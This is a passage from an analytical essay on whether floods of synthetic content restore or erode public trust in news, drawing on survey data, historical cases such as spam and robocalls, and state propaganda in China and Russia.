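Americans' trust in the media was falling long before chatbots could have affected it. In the 1970s, between 68% and 72% of Americans had confidence in the media, according to Gallup's *Trust in Media at New Low of 28% in U.S* (2025). The share had fallen to 53% by 1997, when few people read news online. It dropped to 44% in 2004 and has not been a majority since.

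The apparent effect of AI therefore depends on the starting point. Trust has fallen by 12 points since 2018, when it was 45%. But Gallup's *Americans' Trust in Media Remains at Trend Low* reports trust of 32% in 2016 and again in 2023, the first reading after ChatGPT's release, and it has risen by one point since either year. Trust also fell by 21 points between 1997 and 2016, or about 1.1 points a year. Another decade at that rate would have brought it to about 21% in 2026, 12 points below the actual figure. Crediting AI with that difference would be as unjustified as blaming it for the fall since 2018.

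Party politics has affected trust in news more than any change in synthetic content has. Republicans and Democrats use many of the same platforms and see many of the same fakes, yet in Gallup's series one party gained 14 points in a year while the other gained none. Democrats' trust rose sharply after Donald Trump's election in 2016. Pew's figure for Republicans rose from 40% in September 2024 to 53% in March 2025, with a presidential election in between, then fell to 44%.

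The likely effect of AI is small next to these swings. The quiz at Süddeutsche Zeitung lowered trust across outlets by about 0.05 standard deviations. If half the public trusts the news, a shift of that size would change a poll by about two points. Even an effect twice as big could easily go unnoticed in a series that moved by 11 points in six months. The surveys can rule out a sudden and complete collapse, but not a slow loss or gain of a point or so a year.

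Differences between countries are even larger. In the 2025 Digital News Report, trust in news ranged from 67% in Finland to 22% in Greece and Hungary. Finns and Greeks got the same chatbots at about the same time and use many of the same apps, so the 45-point gap must come mostly from older differences, such as those in politics, public broadcasting and newspaper ownership.

AI may still affect trust, and its effects may differ between Finland and Greece because people there start with different institutions to fall back on. To show that, researchers would need to measure how much synthetic content people encounter in each country, which the trust surveys don't do.

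### Where people go to check a doubtful story

Reuters Institute's *How the public checks information it thinks might be wrong* reports what people in the institute's 2025 survey said they usually do when they want to check something important that they suspect is false. This question is closer to the restoration argument than one about general trust. News sources they trust were the most common answer, just ahead of official sources, such as government websites, and search engines. But 62% of people did not name news sources, and 13% said they didn't know what they would do.

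Some people would reach news outlets indirectly. Of those who would use a search engine, 26% said they would look for news outlets in the results, and 30% of those who would use social media or video platforms said the same. Including these people, 43% would rely on publishers directly or indirectly.

The brands people named are mildly encouraging because people seem to be more selective about sources when accuracy matters, as calibrated trust would require. In Britain, respondents often mentioned the BBC and upmarket newspapers but not the very popular MailOnline. In Germany, the public broadcasters ARD and ZDF came first, and the tabloid Bild was missing from the top ten despite its large audience. The United States is a partial exception, since Fox News was among the top names there although many people in the center and on the left distrust it.

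A flood of fakes would probably send some people to those brands more than others. In Denmark, Finland and Sweden, where trust in news is high, about half the respondents said they would turn to news sources. Fewer did in France, Italy and Spain, where trust is lower. Within countries, too, people who trust the news are more likely to use it for checking. People understandably check with sources they already trust, so growing doubt would help news outlets most where trust is already high and they need the help least. The Süddeutsche Zeitung experiment showed the same pattern on a small scale, since the extra visits came from the paper's heavy readers.

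People with little formal education, about a fifth of the sample, were much less likely than the highly educated to name news media, official sources, search engines or fact-checkers as places to check a story. Among another fifth, who couldn't say where they stood between left and right, 29% did not know how they would check one, and those who did know were relatively likely to ask a friend or look at other users' comments. These people may have no institution that they think of as theirs, which doesn't necessarily make them cynical. The argument that a good newspaper is becoming more valuable doesn't apply to them.

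Adults aged 18 to 34 named news media, official sources and search engines as places to check information about as often as older adults did. But they were much more likely to also name social media, other users' comments and AI chatbots. A chatbot may well give the right answer, but some people will then be checking synthetic content with more synthetic content, and the publisher whose reporting the chatbot draws on may never get a visit.

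### Worry and behavior

The Reuters Institute warns that many survey respondents may overestimate how often and how thoroughly they check the news. Even if their answers are accurate, the restoration argument applies only to a minority. If all of the 62% who worry about false news checked it, and 43% of them ended up at a publisher, that would be about 27% of the public. The real share is likely lower, because worrying is much easier than checking.

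Records of what people do suggest how much lower the actual rate of checking is. In the Pew study of Google searches described in the previous section, people clicked on a source cited in an AI summary in about 1% of visits to pages with a summary. Most searches aren't attempts to check a suspicious story, so this figure understates how often people check such stories. But listing sources under a summary makes checking about as easy as it can be, and people almost never clicked on them.

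Growing worry has not brought more paying readers either. Worry rose by four points in a year, while the share of people who pay for online news stayed at 17%. The New York Times gained digital subscribers over roughly the same period, but that could have happened without a larger share of the public paying for reliable news, if readers switched from smaller titles or added a second subscription.

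People's use of a news source generally doesn't follow their trust in it very closely. In the United States, about half of adults under 30 have little or no trust in information from social media, yet young people use it for news more than any other age group. They may keep watching what they don't trust because it is free and already on the screen, and checking it would interrupt their viewing. People often put up with a free feed they distrust, whereas the scarcity argument treats distrust as a reason to leave a source.

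People may also act on their doubts in ways these surveys don't record. A reader who ignores a suspicious clip and waits for the evening news has responded sensibly without clicking on, checking or buying anything. People who don't know how to check a story but rarely believe strangers' videos may be doing fine too. To find out, researchers would have to follow the same people over time and record what they saw, what they believed and whether it was true. The trust polls measure only feelings, and people report a good deal more worry than they act on.

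## Earlier floods: newspapers, spam, robocalls and the 2016 fake news alarm

Chatbots that write convincing text have been public for only four years, so surveys can't yet show how a flood of synthetic content ends. Earlier floods have a longer record. Americans have lived through invented newspaper stories, email spam, robocalls and, in 2016, a wave of fabricated election news. They kept reading newspapers and using email, but most no longer answer calls from strangers.

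### Newspapers, 1870 to 1920

Newspapers became cheaper to print after 1870. According to *The Rise of the Fourth Estate* (Gentzkow, Glaeser and Goldin, 2006), the inflation-adjusted price of newsprint fell by about four-fifths between 1870 and 1910, mainly because mills began making paper from wood pulp instead of rags. Daily newspaper circulation in the United States rose from 2.6 million in 1870 to 33 million in 1920.

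Much of what 19th-century newspapers printed was unreliable. In 1870, 89% of big-city dailies openly belonged to a political party. When the New York Sun broke the Crédit Mobilier scandal in 1872, it published a letter in which a congressman described placing shares in a railroad contractor with other politicians. Of the eight pro-government papers that Gentzkow and colleagues examined, four never properly reported the letter and the other four took about two weeks to do so.

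Some reporters made things up. The historian Andie Tucher, in Rorotoko's *Not Exactly Lying* (2023), describes journalists who defended inventing interviews with people who wouldn't talk, and cinemagoers who paid to see battles in Cuba but were shown New Jersey guardsmen in costume. "Faking" even had positive connotations until about 1900, as Notre Dame Magazine's *What I'm Reading* notes. But when the Black journalist Ida B. Wells showed that southern papers were lying about Black men attacking white women, white editors dismissed her work as "Ida Wells fakes," an example of the liar's dividend more than a century before the term existed.

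Newspaper readers grew suspicious but kept buying. In 1908 the trade journal *Editor & Publisher* asked whether newspapers were nearing a crisis, because many readers did not believe their paper (Rodgers 2007, *The Problems of Journalism*). Yet daily sales in the large cities rose from 0.45 copies per resident in 1900 to 0.58 in 1910.

Meanwhile, independent titles grew from 11% of big-city dailies in 1870 to 62% in 1920, or 40% without those that called themselves "independent-Republican" or "independent-Democratic." Until 1910, most of the increase came from new papers rather than party papers that became independent. By the Teapot Dome scandal of the 1920s, over government oil leases, the papers in the sample had practically stopped calling their opponents liars in news stories. Some still left things out, and at least three Republican papers printed nothing about the leases for more than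 two weeks after the story broke.

Gentzkow and colleagues explain the shift with a model in which a newspaper that hides a story embarrassing to its party gets a reward, such as a government printing contract, but loses the readers who would have bought that day's issue for the story. The newspaper prints the story if C × (a − c) is more than the reward, where C is the number of extra readers, a is the advertising income from each and c is the cost of printing a copy.

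Suppose the reward for keeping quiet is worth $300. A newspaper that would gain 10,000 readers by printing the story, and make one cent of profit on each, would earn only $100, so it keeps quiet. If cheaper newsprint and more advertising double the profit per reader, and the city's growth doubles the number of extra readers, the newspaper would earn $400, so it prints the story.

This mechanism doesn't fully apply to AI. Cheap newsprint cut the cost of printing honest reports and hoaxes equally, and the telegraph made real news cheaper to gather. Generative AI mostly cuts the cost of producing material that isn't based on reporting, which lets lies back into the market in Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet's model.

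Historians also disagree about how much of the change was commercial. Petrova (2009), in *Newspapers and Parties*, studied about 7,300 newspapers in the early 1880s and found more independent ones where advertising paid better. Petrova estimates that rising advertising rates explain 32% of the growth in independent papers between 1881 and 1886, but that is roughly 0.6 of a percentage point out of only about 1.9. Party newspapers could also receive public money. One Brooklyn law allowed up to $100,000 for publishing the city's laws in four official party newspapers. In county seats, which had more of these contracts to award, fewer papers were independent even though advertising rates were higher.

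Schudson (2001), in *The objectivity norm in American journalism*, doubts that neutrality was ever the most profitable choice, since William Randolph Hearst and Joseph Pulitzer led the circulation race with strident partisan papers. On this account, objectivity became a moral rule only in the 1920s, partly because reporters wanted to set themselves apart from the new trade of public relations. (One New York editor had drawn up a list of 1,400 press agents and urged publishers to refuse their material.)

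Hirano and Snyder (2024) find in *Measuring the Partisan Behavior of U.S. Newspapers, 1880 to 1980* that partisan coverage declined nearly as much between 1920 and 1980 as between 1880 and 1920, and that growth in population and wealth explains only a small part of the decline. They also cite a 1928 complaint that newspapers always answered "independent" when asked about their politics. Market pressure probably contributed to the decline, but slowly and along with other causes.

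In 1913 the New York World set up a Bureau of Accuracy and Fair Play, which investigated complaints and set penalties for carelessness and faking. The American Society of Newspaper Editors adopted the first nationwide code of ethics in April 1923, about half a century after independent papers began to spread. Nobody was polling the public about trust in newspapers then, and Gallup first asked its question about trust in the media in 1972. Historians can therefore show that newspapers behaved better, but not that readers trusted them again.

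Advertisers paid for much of the improvement. They supplied about 50% of newspaper income in 1880 and 64% in 1910, while the real price of a typical reader's subscription fell by more than half between 1880 and 1920. Much of that advertising has since moved to search engines and social feeds, so newspapers now have to ask readers to pay for improvements.

### Email spam

Email made sending messages almost free. In 2008, researchers who had infiltrated a spam network counted 28 attempted purchases from nearly 350 million messages advertising a fake pharmacy. So few purchases would not have covered postage on paper mail. People complained, hid their addresses and deleted a lot of messages, but few could do without email, which they needed for work and increasingly for banking and shopping.

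Spam filters did the most to restore trust in email. One influential method, which the programmer Paul Graham popularized in a 2002 essay, counts how often each word appears in a user's spam and in their genuine mail. It then combines the evidence using the same arithmetic as the bribery example in the section on the liar's dividend. Suppose half of all mail is spam, "refinance" is 20 times as common in spam, and "congratulations" is 10 times as common. Treating the words as independent, a message with both is 200 times as likely to be spam as genuine, a 99.5% chance. But if the message also contains a colleague's name, which is 100 times as common in genuine mail, the chance drops to 67%, and a cautious filter will let it through.

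A spam filter has to get better as spam grows just to keep an inbox equally clean. If it catches 99% of spam and someone receives 100 genuine messages and 900 spam messages, nine spam messages get through and make up 8% of the inbox. If spammers send ten times as much, 90 get through and make up nearly half of the inbox. The filter would then have to catch 99.9% of spam to bring the share back to 8%.

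Filters also need to know who sent a message, and the original email system let anyone put any address in the "From" line. Engineers closed most of this gap with three standards:

- SPF (2006) lets the owner of a domain, such as a bank's web address, publish a list of the servers that may send its mail.
- DKIM (2007) has the sending server sign each message with a private key, which the receiver checks against a public key that the domain's owner has published.
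- DMARC (2012) checks that the domain that passed either test matches the one the reader sees, and lets its owner tell receivers to quarantine or reject mail that fails.

Email authentication lets a domain build a reputation, so a spammer who ruins one domain's reputation has to start again with another. It doesn't show that a message is honest, since a spammer can register a domain and authenticate the mail sent from it. Content Credentials would similarly let the makers of pictures build reputations.

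Google and Yahoo did not require bulk senders to authenticate their email with SPF, DKIM and DMARC until February 2024, 18 years after the first of these standards came out. Google's rule covers anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail addresses, and those senders must also keep spam complaints below 0.3%.

All this favors large providers. If a spam campaign reaches a million Gmail users, complaints from the first few thousand can protect the rest. A university with its own mail server may receive 20 copies and one complaint, which gives its filter little to learn from. Small servers also have trouble sending mail, because filters are more likely to flag messages from unfamiliar servers, and the owners may never find out why their messages land in spam folders. Many organizations have given up running their own servers and moved their mail to Google or Microsoft.

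Spam still made up about 47% of all email traffic in 2024, according to the security company Kaspersky. The economists Justin Rao and David Reiley estimated in 2012 that it cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and their clients took in about $200 million worldwide. Carefully targeted fakes also still get past filters. Americans reported losing about $2.8 billion in 2024 to scams in which someone poses by email as a boss or supplier, according to the FBI. Filters made the inbox usable, but they didn't make strangers' emails trustworthy, and most people still rightly ignore them.

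### Robocalls

Internet calling let callers dial millions of numbers by computer, much as email had let people send messages in bulk. Callers could also display any number they liked on the recipient's phone, often one that looked local. Robocalls to American numbers rose from 18 billion in 2017 to 26.3 billion in 2018, according to estimates by the call-screening company Hiya reported in Shenandoah Country Q102's *STUDY* (2019).

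In a July 2020 survey, eight in ten Americans said they don't generally answer their cellphone when an unknown number calls, according to Pew Research Center's *Most Americans don't answer cellphone calls from unknown numbers*. Most of them had not given up on the phone altogether, since 67% of adults said they ignore the call but check for a voicemail, and only 14% said they generally ignore the voicemail too, according to beSpacific's *Most Americans don't answer cellphone calls from unknown numbers*.

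Their caution was reasonable. The radio station cites a forecast that spam would make up as much as half of all cellphone calls in 2019. If it did, and 60% of genuine calls came from people in the recipient's contacts, then of every 100 calls, 50 would be spam and 20 would be genuine calls from unknown numbers. About 71% of calls from unknown numbers would therefore be spam. By comparison, readers in the earlier hypothetical news example gave up once 40% of stories were fake.

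The remedy is STIR/SHAKEN, which resembles DKIM for phone calls. The caller's phone company signs each call with one of three grades. The top grade means the company knows the customer and that the customer may use the number. The middle grade means it knows only the customer, and the lowest means it knows only where the call entered its network. The recipient's phone company checks the signature and can show a mark on the recipient's screen. Congress ordered the change in 2019, and the largest carriers had to comply by the end of June 2021.

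Call signing has helped less than authentication helped email. Older phone equipment that doesn't use internet technology drops the signature, much as social platforms strip credentials from pictures. A robocaller can also rent real numbers and get a good grade with them. The call-blocking company YouMail, which counts more calls than Hiya, estimated around 50 billion or more robocalls each year from 2021 to 2024.

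Answer rates don't seem to have recovered either, although nobody seems to have repeated Pew's question. TMCnet's *Majority of the Public Do Not Answer Unknown Calls* describes a survey by the National Cellular Directory, which sells a caller identification service and so has an interest in the result. Most people still didn't answer unknown calls, even though the article mentions STIR/SHAKEN as a defense already in use. In a YouGov survey of several countries, only 13% of Americans said they often answer numbers they don't recognize, compared with 32% of people in India.

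Honest callers also suffered when people ignored calls from unknown numbers. Pew Research Center published its figures in *The Challenges of Contact Tracing as U.S. Battles COVID-19* (2020) because health workers were then trying to phone people who had been near someone infected. If people behaved as they said, 19 in 100 would have answered such a call, 67 would have listened to a message if the tracer left one, and 14 would have done neither.

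### The 2016 fake news alarm

In 2016 people found that they could make money from invented political stories by publishing them on sites that looked like newspapers and letting them spread on Facebook. The alarm came after the November election, when BuzzFeed News calculated that the 20 most successful false election stories had drawn 8.7 million reactions, comments and shares on Facebook in the last three months of the campaign, compared with 7.4 million for the top 20 stories from major news outlets.

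The aftermath of the 2016 alarm seems at first to be the best evidence that fakes restore trust. In Gallup's September polls, the share of Democrats who trusted the mass media rose from 51% in 2016, before the election, to between 68% and 76% from 2017 to 2022. The New York Times also gained 276,000 digital news subscriptions in the last quarter of 2016, its best quarter since it began charging online readers in 2011. In Reuters Institute surveys, the share of Americans who paid for online news rose from 9% in 2016 to 16% in 2017.

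Republicans' trust did not follow, though they had seen the same false stories, many of them written for Republicans, and heard the same warnings. Their trust was never above 21% in the decade to 2025, according to Mediaite's *Trust in Media Sinks to All-Time Low*. That was far below the 33% that Gallup reported in 2023 as their average over the whole series. President Trump had also begun using "fake news" to mean the mainstream press, so Republicans and Democrats who worried about fake news could be worrying about opposite things.

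Democrats made up most of the increase in trust between 2016 and 2018. They are about three in ten American adults, and their 25-point gain accounts for seven or eight points of the 13-point rise among all adults. If alarm about fakes were the only cause, trust should have risen in both parties, though not necessarily equally. Many Democrats probably turned to the press as a check on Trump, and would have done so even without invented stories. The Times appealed to this mood in February 2017 with an advertising campaign about how hard the truth is to find.

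Partisanship doesn't explain everything either. Democrats' trust fell to 58% in 2023, when a Democrat was president, and did not recover when Trump returned to office in 2025, so opposition to him wasn't enough to raise it a second time. The rise also depended heavily on age, at least by its end. In 2024, 74% of Democrats aged 65 and over trusted the media, compared with 31% of those under 30, who get much more of their news from the feeds where fakes spread. If meeting fakes drove people back to established outlets, one might expect younger Democrats to trust the media more, although older people have other reasons to like newspapers.

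It seems that party affiliation determined who responded, and that the alarm gave those people another reason to turn to outlets they already partly trusted.

Democrats' extra trust lasted about six years, but the increase in paying for news has lasted longer. In most years since 2020, about a fifth of Americans have paid for online news. Süddeutsche Zeitung's readers also kept their subscriptions after they stopped visiting the site more often, so paying may be an easier habit to keep than reading or believing. Subscribers bore most of the cost, while the platforms that had spread the stories paid for some fact-checking. Meta, Facebook's parent company, started a fact-checking program in December 2016 and ended it in the United States in 2025.

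### What separates repair from abandonment

The four floods differ in who was able to sort good material from bad, what failure cost them and how easily the public could leave:

| Flood | Who could sort it | What they lost by failing | What it cost the public to leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspapers | Publishers | Readers and advertisers, to rival papers | A lot, with no radio or television |
| Email spam | Email providers | Users, to rival providers | A lot, for work and banking |
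| Robocalls | Phone companies | Little, since every network had them | Little, with voicemail and a contact list |
| Fabricated news, 2016 | Social platforms | Some goodwill and advertising | Little for casual readers |
| Synthetic content | Mostly social platforms | Little while people keep watching | Little for casual readers |

In the two cases where trust recovered, people could not easily leave, and those who failed to sort good content from bad suffered for it. People who needed email put up with bad filters until good ones arrived, and providers knew that users would move to whoever had the best one. Phone users could easily ignore unknown callers, so they did, and phone companies had less reason to hurry. By this measure synthetic content looks more like robocalls, except for people who need the news for their work.

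In another respect, synthetic content is more like spam. A filter can examine a whole email before anyone reads it, but a phone call has no content until someone answers, so the phone company has little more than a number to judge by. Platforms can scan every clip before showing it, as Deezer does with songs, and watch how the first few thousand viewers react.

A spam filter can learn which messages people don't want from the ones they report, without checking whether any of them are true. Platforms can filter out slop that bores or annoys people in the same way. But people share a good deepfake because they like it or it makes them angry, so a platform that learns from their reactions will spread it further. Those reactions don't show whether the deepfake is real, so someone usually has to check.

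That leaves the sender's reputation, which mattered in every case where trust recovered. A newspaper had a name on its front page, and an email domain has a history. A new video account is free and has no past, so losing it is no punishment, and few genuine photographs yet carry credentials that would let their source build a reputation. Without such a system for phone calls, people answer only the numbers they know. The equivalent for news is to believe a few familiar outlets and people, reliable or not, and ignore everyone else.

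If platforms do repair their feeds the way providers repaired email, small publishers are likely to suffer. A filter that relies on reputation will favor outlets with long track records. It could treat a new local news site, with few readers and no record, much as Gmail treats a small mail server, and the site's owner might never learn why nobody sees the stories.

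## Governments and politicians that flood the public with content

A government that floods social media can succeed if people merely stop looking at an awkward subject or give up trying to work out what happened, whereas spammers need a few people to buy something. China and Russia have flooded their own publics for more than a decade, so people there have had far longer to adapt than readers of synthetic content have. If saturation pushes people toward reliable sources, some people in those countries should have gone looking for them by now.

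### Flooding as a tax on attention

In *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, Roberts (2017) divides censorship into fear, friction and flooding. Fear is the threat of punishment, which in China falls mainly on journalists, activists and people with large online followings. Friction makes information harder to reach, for example by blocking a website or deleting posts. Flooding adds so much other material that people have to work harder to find the information or judge its quality.

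Roberts compares friction and flooding to a tax, paid mostly in time. Anyone willing to spend the time can still learn what happened, but most people don't bother. In *Censored* (2018), Roberts argues that flooding works by making the alternatives easier to find. Cheerful posts about something else are also much less likely than deletion to make people suspicious. People who notice censorship are often angry or curious about it, and in Roberts's online experiments, those who encountered it supported it less afterwards.

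### China: changing the subject

Journalists and scholars long believed that the Chinese government paid people to argue with its critics online. They called these people the "50-cent party," after the rumored fee per post. *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2017) checked this against emails that an anonymous blogger leaked from the propaganda office of Zhanggong, a district of about 470,000 people in southeastern China. Workers had emailed the office copies of their posts to claim credit for completing assignments, and the researchers extracted 43,757 of these posts. Nearly all came from staff at more than 200 government offices, including a tax bureau and a court. The researchers found no sign of bots, or of anyone earning 50 cents a post.

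King and colleagues then looked for similar accounts elsewhere. They took a random sample of 100 counties and picked out accounts that had commented on or forwarded the county government's posts on Weibo, a Chinese microblogging site, and had ten or fewer followers. They compared what these accounts posted with the leaked posts, and with posts by people whom other users had accused of belonging to the 50-cent party:

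| Type of post | Accused users | Leaked posts | Suspected accounts in 100 counties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerleading for China or its heroes | 5% | about 80% | 64% |
| Praise or suggestions without argument | 22% | 14% | 9% |
| Factual reporting | 8% | very few | 18% |
| Argument with critics, or praise of leaders | 36% | almost none | 4% |
| Taunting foreign countries | 29% | almost none | 4% |

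Chinese internet users suspected the wrong people of flooding the internet with posts. They accused those who argued for the government, while the officials who wrote the posts mostly avoided arguments.

To check their guesses about accounts, the researchers posed as ordinary users and asked the owners, in flattering terms, whether they had experience of "online commenting." Of those who replied, 59% of the suspected accounts said yes, compared with 57% of accounts known from the leak and 19% of a random sample of other users. Only 6.5% replied, but the first two figures are so similar that they are good evidence that most of the guesses were right.

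The researchers estimated a total of 448 million posts a year for the whole country. They started from a leak in one district that contained 30,215 posts from a single year. They had found 1,031 suspected accounts in the district, but only 202 of them were in the leak, so they multiplied the posts by about five. They then scaled up by the number of internet users, first to the province and then to China. The estimate depends heavily on one district and on that factor of five. If half of the 829 accounts outside the leak had belonged to ordinary users, the total would be about 270 million.

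Even 448 million posts is a small number by Chinese standards. About 212 million of them went to commercial sites, where they made up roughly one in 380 of the some 80 billion posts a year. (King and colleagues give one in 178, which seems to include the posts on government websites.) By comparison, Pew's detector flagged one in ten web pages as AI-written.

Any effect must therefore come from timing. The Zhanggong office produced 1,100 posts immediately after riots in Shanshan, in the far west of China, 3,500 after an explosion at a railway station in Urumqi, and more than 18,000 around the Tomb Sweeping festival, a traditional time for protest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that residents write 500 comments about a riot on a local forum, and a typical visitor reads 20. If officials add 1,100 posts about national heroes, only about six of those 20 will be about the riot.

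A post praising national heroes can be accurate, so a fact-checker would have nothing to correct. The same is true of a lot of slop. Provenance records and labels help people avoid fakes, but people still spend time scrolling past harmless filler.

King and colleagues inferred from the posts' content and timing that the government meant to distract people. They could not measure how distracting the posts were, so their study is much better evidence of what the government does than of whether the distraction works.

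### When Chinese readers went looking

A virtual private network (VPN) lets people in China reach foreign sites that the government blocks. Only about 3% to 5% of urban residents reported using one, according to Roberts's testimony. Twitter was blocked in mainland China but not in Hong Kong, and it had about as many regular users in each, although the mainland had around 100 times as many people online.

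Most people who stayed behind the firewall said they had no reason to get past it, didn't know how, or found it too much trouble. Few said they were afraid. Only half of urban internet users knew the firewall existed. Those who did get past it tended to be younger, richer, better educated and more interested in politics, which is why Roberts calls censorship a regressive tax. The Reuters Institute found a similar divide by education in how people check doubtful stories.

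People did make the effort to get around censorship when something interrupted their routine. In 2014 the Chinese government suddenly blocked Instagram during protests in Hong Kong. Roberts and a colleague, William Hobbs, believe that this led to millions of VPN downloads. Use of Twitter, Facebook and Wikipedia, which were already blocked, rose afterwards. Many more people also used VPNs in the days after the 2015 Tianjin warehouse explosion. Roberts calls this response to crises and sudden blocks the "Achilles heel" of friction-based censorship, according to Stanford's *China's Great Firewall Is Built on Friction-based Censorship, Says Margaret Roberts*.

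This is the best evidence from China for the restoration argument, but people paid for better information only when they had lost something they used every day or urgently needed to know what was going on. A gradual increase in slop creates neither situation, but a convincing deepfake during a flood or a bank run might. People who found a reliable source that way could keep using it, as the new VPN users seem to have done for a while.

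### Russia: many stories at once

Russian propaganda relies more on contradiction. *The Russian "Firehose of Falsehood" Propaganda Model* (Paul and Matthews, 2016), a RAND paper, describes four features: many channels, speed and repetition, no commitment to truth, and no commitment to consistency. After a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine in 2014, Russian sources offered many explanations, few of them plausible. A former employee of a Russian "troll" operation described a quota of 135 comments per 12-hour shift.

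Paul and Matthews use psychology experiments to explain why flooding the public with content might work. People tend to believe the first account they hear, find repeated statements more credible, and often remember a claim after forgetting that it came from a bad source. Contradictions do less damage when they come from different speakers. The experiments were on other topics, and the paper includes no measurements of Russian audiences.

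In a talk that RAND summarized in *Beyond the Headlines* (2016), Paul made almost exactly the collapse argument, that if most sources deserve distrust, people will probably discount the few trustworthy ones too. In Campante and colleagues' model, reliable sources can gain readers instead. Russia is a reasonable place to look for either effect.

### What Russian viewers believe

Alyukov (2023), in *Harnessing Distrust*, ran eight focus groups in St. Petersburg and Moscow in 2016 and 2017. The 56 participants watched three reports about Ukraine from Channel One, the most popular state channel, and discussed each one. They most often judged a report by looking for signs of manipulation, such as dramatic music or constantly repeated phrases. One participant quoted the saying that the truth is always in the middle.

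Many of them nevertheless believed particular stories, and their general distrust of the media made some of the propaganda more believable. Channel One presented the protesters in eastern Ukraine as ordinary people worried about wages and safety, and viewers who distrusted politics found these people convincing because they did not seem political. When participants drew on their own experience, they were less likely to accept a report on the channel's authority, but more likely to accept it because the people in it seemed authentic.

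A viewer like this could truthfully tell a pollster "I trust no one" and still believe an invented clip of a weeping pensioner. These viewers were cynical about institutions, but their cynicism was not generalized. This evidence comes from a few dozen people before the full-scale war. The statistics show which remarks tended to go together, so they can't establish cause and effect.

Alyukov sorted most of the participants by political outlook. The largest group, 26 people, was critical of both the government and the opposition and felt unable to understand politics. Another 16 leaned toward the government, and five opposed it. Alyukov (2022), in *Making Sense of the News in an Authoritarian Regime*, adds that viewers often reacted to the news with both criticism and support, without combining the two into a coherent opinion.

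More recent polls suggest that Russians rely less on television for news and trust it less, and that more of them trust no source. In surveys by the Russian pollster FOM, compiled by the analysis site Re: Russia, 87% of Russians in the mid-2010s named television as a main source of news, and more than 55% said they trusted it more than other sources. By early 2026 these figures were 47% and 31%. The share who trusted no source rose from 21% or 22% in 2023 to 32%, while trust in television fell by about ten points.

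Re: Russia infers that people who gave up on television have found nothing to replace it. That is plausible, though the polls don't show whether the same people moved from one answer to the other. The independent Levada Center recorded a smaller fall in trust in television, from about 50% to 45%. Re: Russia attributes the decline mainly to a long war without a visible victory, so flooding may have had little to do with it.

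Russians under 30 have mostly left television for news sites and social media, but not necessarily for independent journalism. Only 33% of them say they trust news sites, and 27% social media. Russia has blocked many independent outlets since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. According to Ridl's *Informational policy*, those outlets struggle to reach people whose online news also comes largely from a pro-government system. News aggregators are the second most popular source after television, partly because they come bundled with email, search and weather forecasts, so people who stop watching Channel One can still see its version of events there.

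A study in Russia in the autumn of 2023 was more encouraging. PONARS Eurasia, a network of scholars, reports that participants became more aware of state television's pro-government bias and more interested in independent sources. They had learned something specific about one source, which is probably why their doubt made them interested in others. American readers of news coverage that blamed social media for misinformation reacted in much the same way. But the Russian study measured interest, and it is harder to make a habit of using independent outlets when the government blocks them.

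### Critics who stop judging

Russian websites and television shows also copy the format of independent fact-checkers to dismiss criticism as fake. In *It's not that simple, we don't know the whole truth*, Zavadskaya and Alyukov tested the effects in an online experiment with 2,949 Russians. Participants read a news item about either a Russian missile attack in Ukraine or inflation, from a pro-government or an anti-government channel. Some then read a fact-check from the other side calling the item disinformation.

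Fact-checks from both sides lowered the item's credibility by about 0.25 points on a four-point scale. A pro-government fact-check about the missile attack had the largest effect, at 0.47 points. Trust in the media in general did not change. On average, participants blamed Russia, Ukraine and the West for the war about as much as before, but they were slightly more likely to say that the situation was too complicated to know who was responsible (a shift of 0.15 points on a scale from −2 to 2).

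The shift came from Putin's critics, who moved by 0.36 points, while his supporters did not clearly move. If contradictory claims had simply confused people, those without a firm opinion should have moved too. Zavadskaya and Alyukov suggest that uncertainty gives critics an excuse to avoid a judgment that is painful and possibly dangerous, but the experiment wasn't designed to test that explanation.

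This is a problem for the restoration argument because the government's critics have the best reasons to look for other sources. It is also a problem for fact-checkers because the anti-government fact-check about the war seemed to push people in the same direction as the pro-government one. But the sample was mostly urban and more educated than the country overall, and each person saw at most one fact-check.

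### How far the comparison goes

Chinese and Russian audiences face censorship and the threat of punishment along with the flood, and researchers can't easily separate the effects. Some people may also hide their opinions from pollsters. In an open society, people can easily and safely read a reliable newspaper, so they should find it easier to respond to a flood by changing sources. The weak response in China and Russia is therefore less of a problem for the argument that a flood restores trust than it seems.

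Other differences point the opposite way. A Russian viewer knows who controls Channel One and can distrust that channel in particular, while someone scrolling through slop often doesn't know who made it. The commercial flood is also far larger than the Chinese government's, although nobody coordinates it to bury a particular story.

In China, the most common reasons for not getting past the firewall were ignorance and inconvenience, which may also be why some Americans don't check suspicious videos. In *China is weaponizing online distraction* (The Monkey Cage, 2018), Roberts argues that flooding is relatively more likely than other forms of censorship in democracies, because laws protecting free speech restrict the use of fear and friction. Research in the United States suggests that flooding can change what people read and share, but whether it has changed votes is disputed.

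### Synthetic posts by elected officials

Officials in democracies now post synthetic content themselves, and some of it is obviously a joke or a provocation. In May 2025 President Trump posted an AI-generated image of himself as pope, and in October he posted an AI video of himself in a fighter jet dumping sludge on protesters. Few people can have thought either was real.

Other posts are closer to deepfakes. In January 2026 the White House posted a photograph of an arrested protester, altered to make her appear to be crying. FTVLive's *That's AI* (2026), a post on a television industry blog, reports that at the end of August Trump shared a synthetic video of huge explosions on Kharg Island, Iran's main oil terminal, as if it were real. Viewers had good reason to think such a strike might have happened, because the United States had been at war with Iran earlier in the year. The blog relies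 on a critic's post on X and gives no technical analysis.

These posts test a part of the restoration argument that slop doesn't, because everyone knows who posted them. Content Credentials could confirm that a video came from the White House, but that would help only if people had reason to believe what the White House posts. A newspaper that passed off synthetic explosions as real would risk losing subscribers. It is less clear whether a president faces a similar risk. Writing about Putin, Paul and Matthews thought that falsehoods clearly traceable to one leader must harm that leader's credibility, but added that many people may expect little honesty from politicians anyway. In the American experiments on false denials, politicians who lied about a real scandal usually gained support.

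Synthetic content from a government may instead reduce trust in its genuine footage. Suppose a government posts 40 real videos of air strikes in a year and 10 synthetic ones without saying which is which. A viewer who can't tell them apart should give each video a one-in-five chance of being fake. Anyone who wants to deny a real strike can then point to the government's own record. Jokes on the same account add to the problem, because readers have to work out whether each post is serious, and many won't bother.
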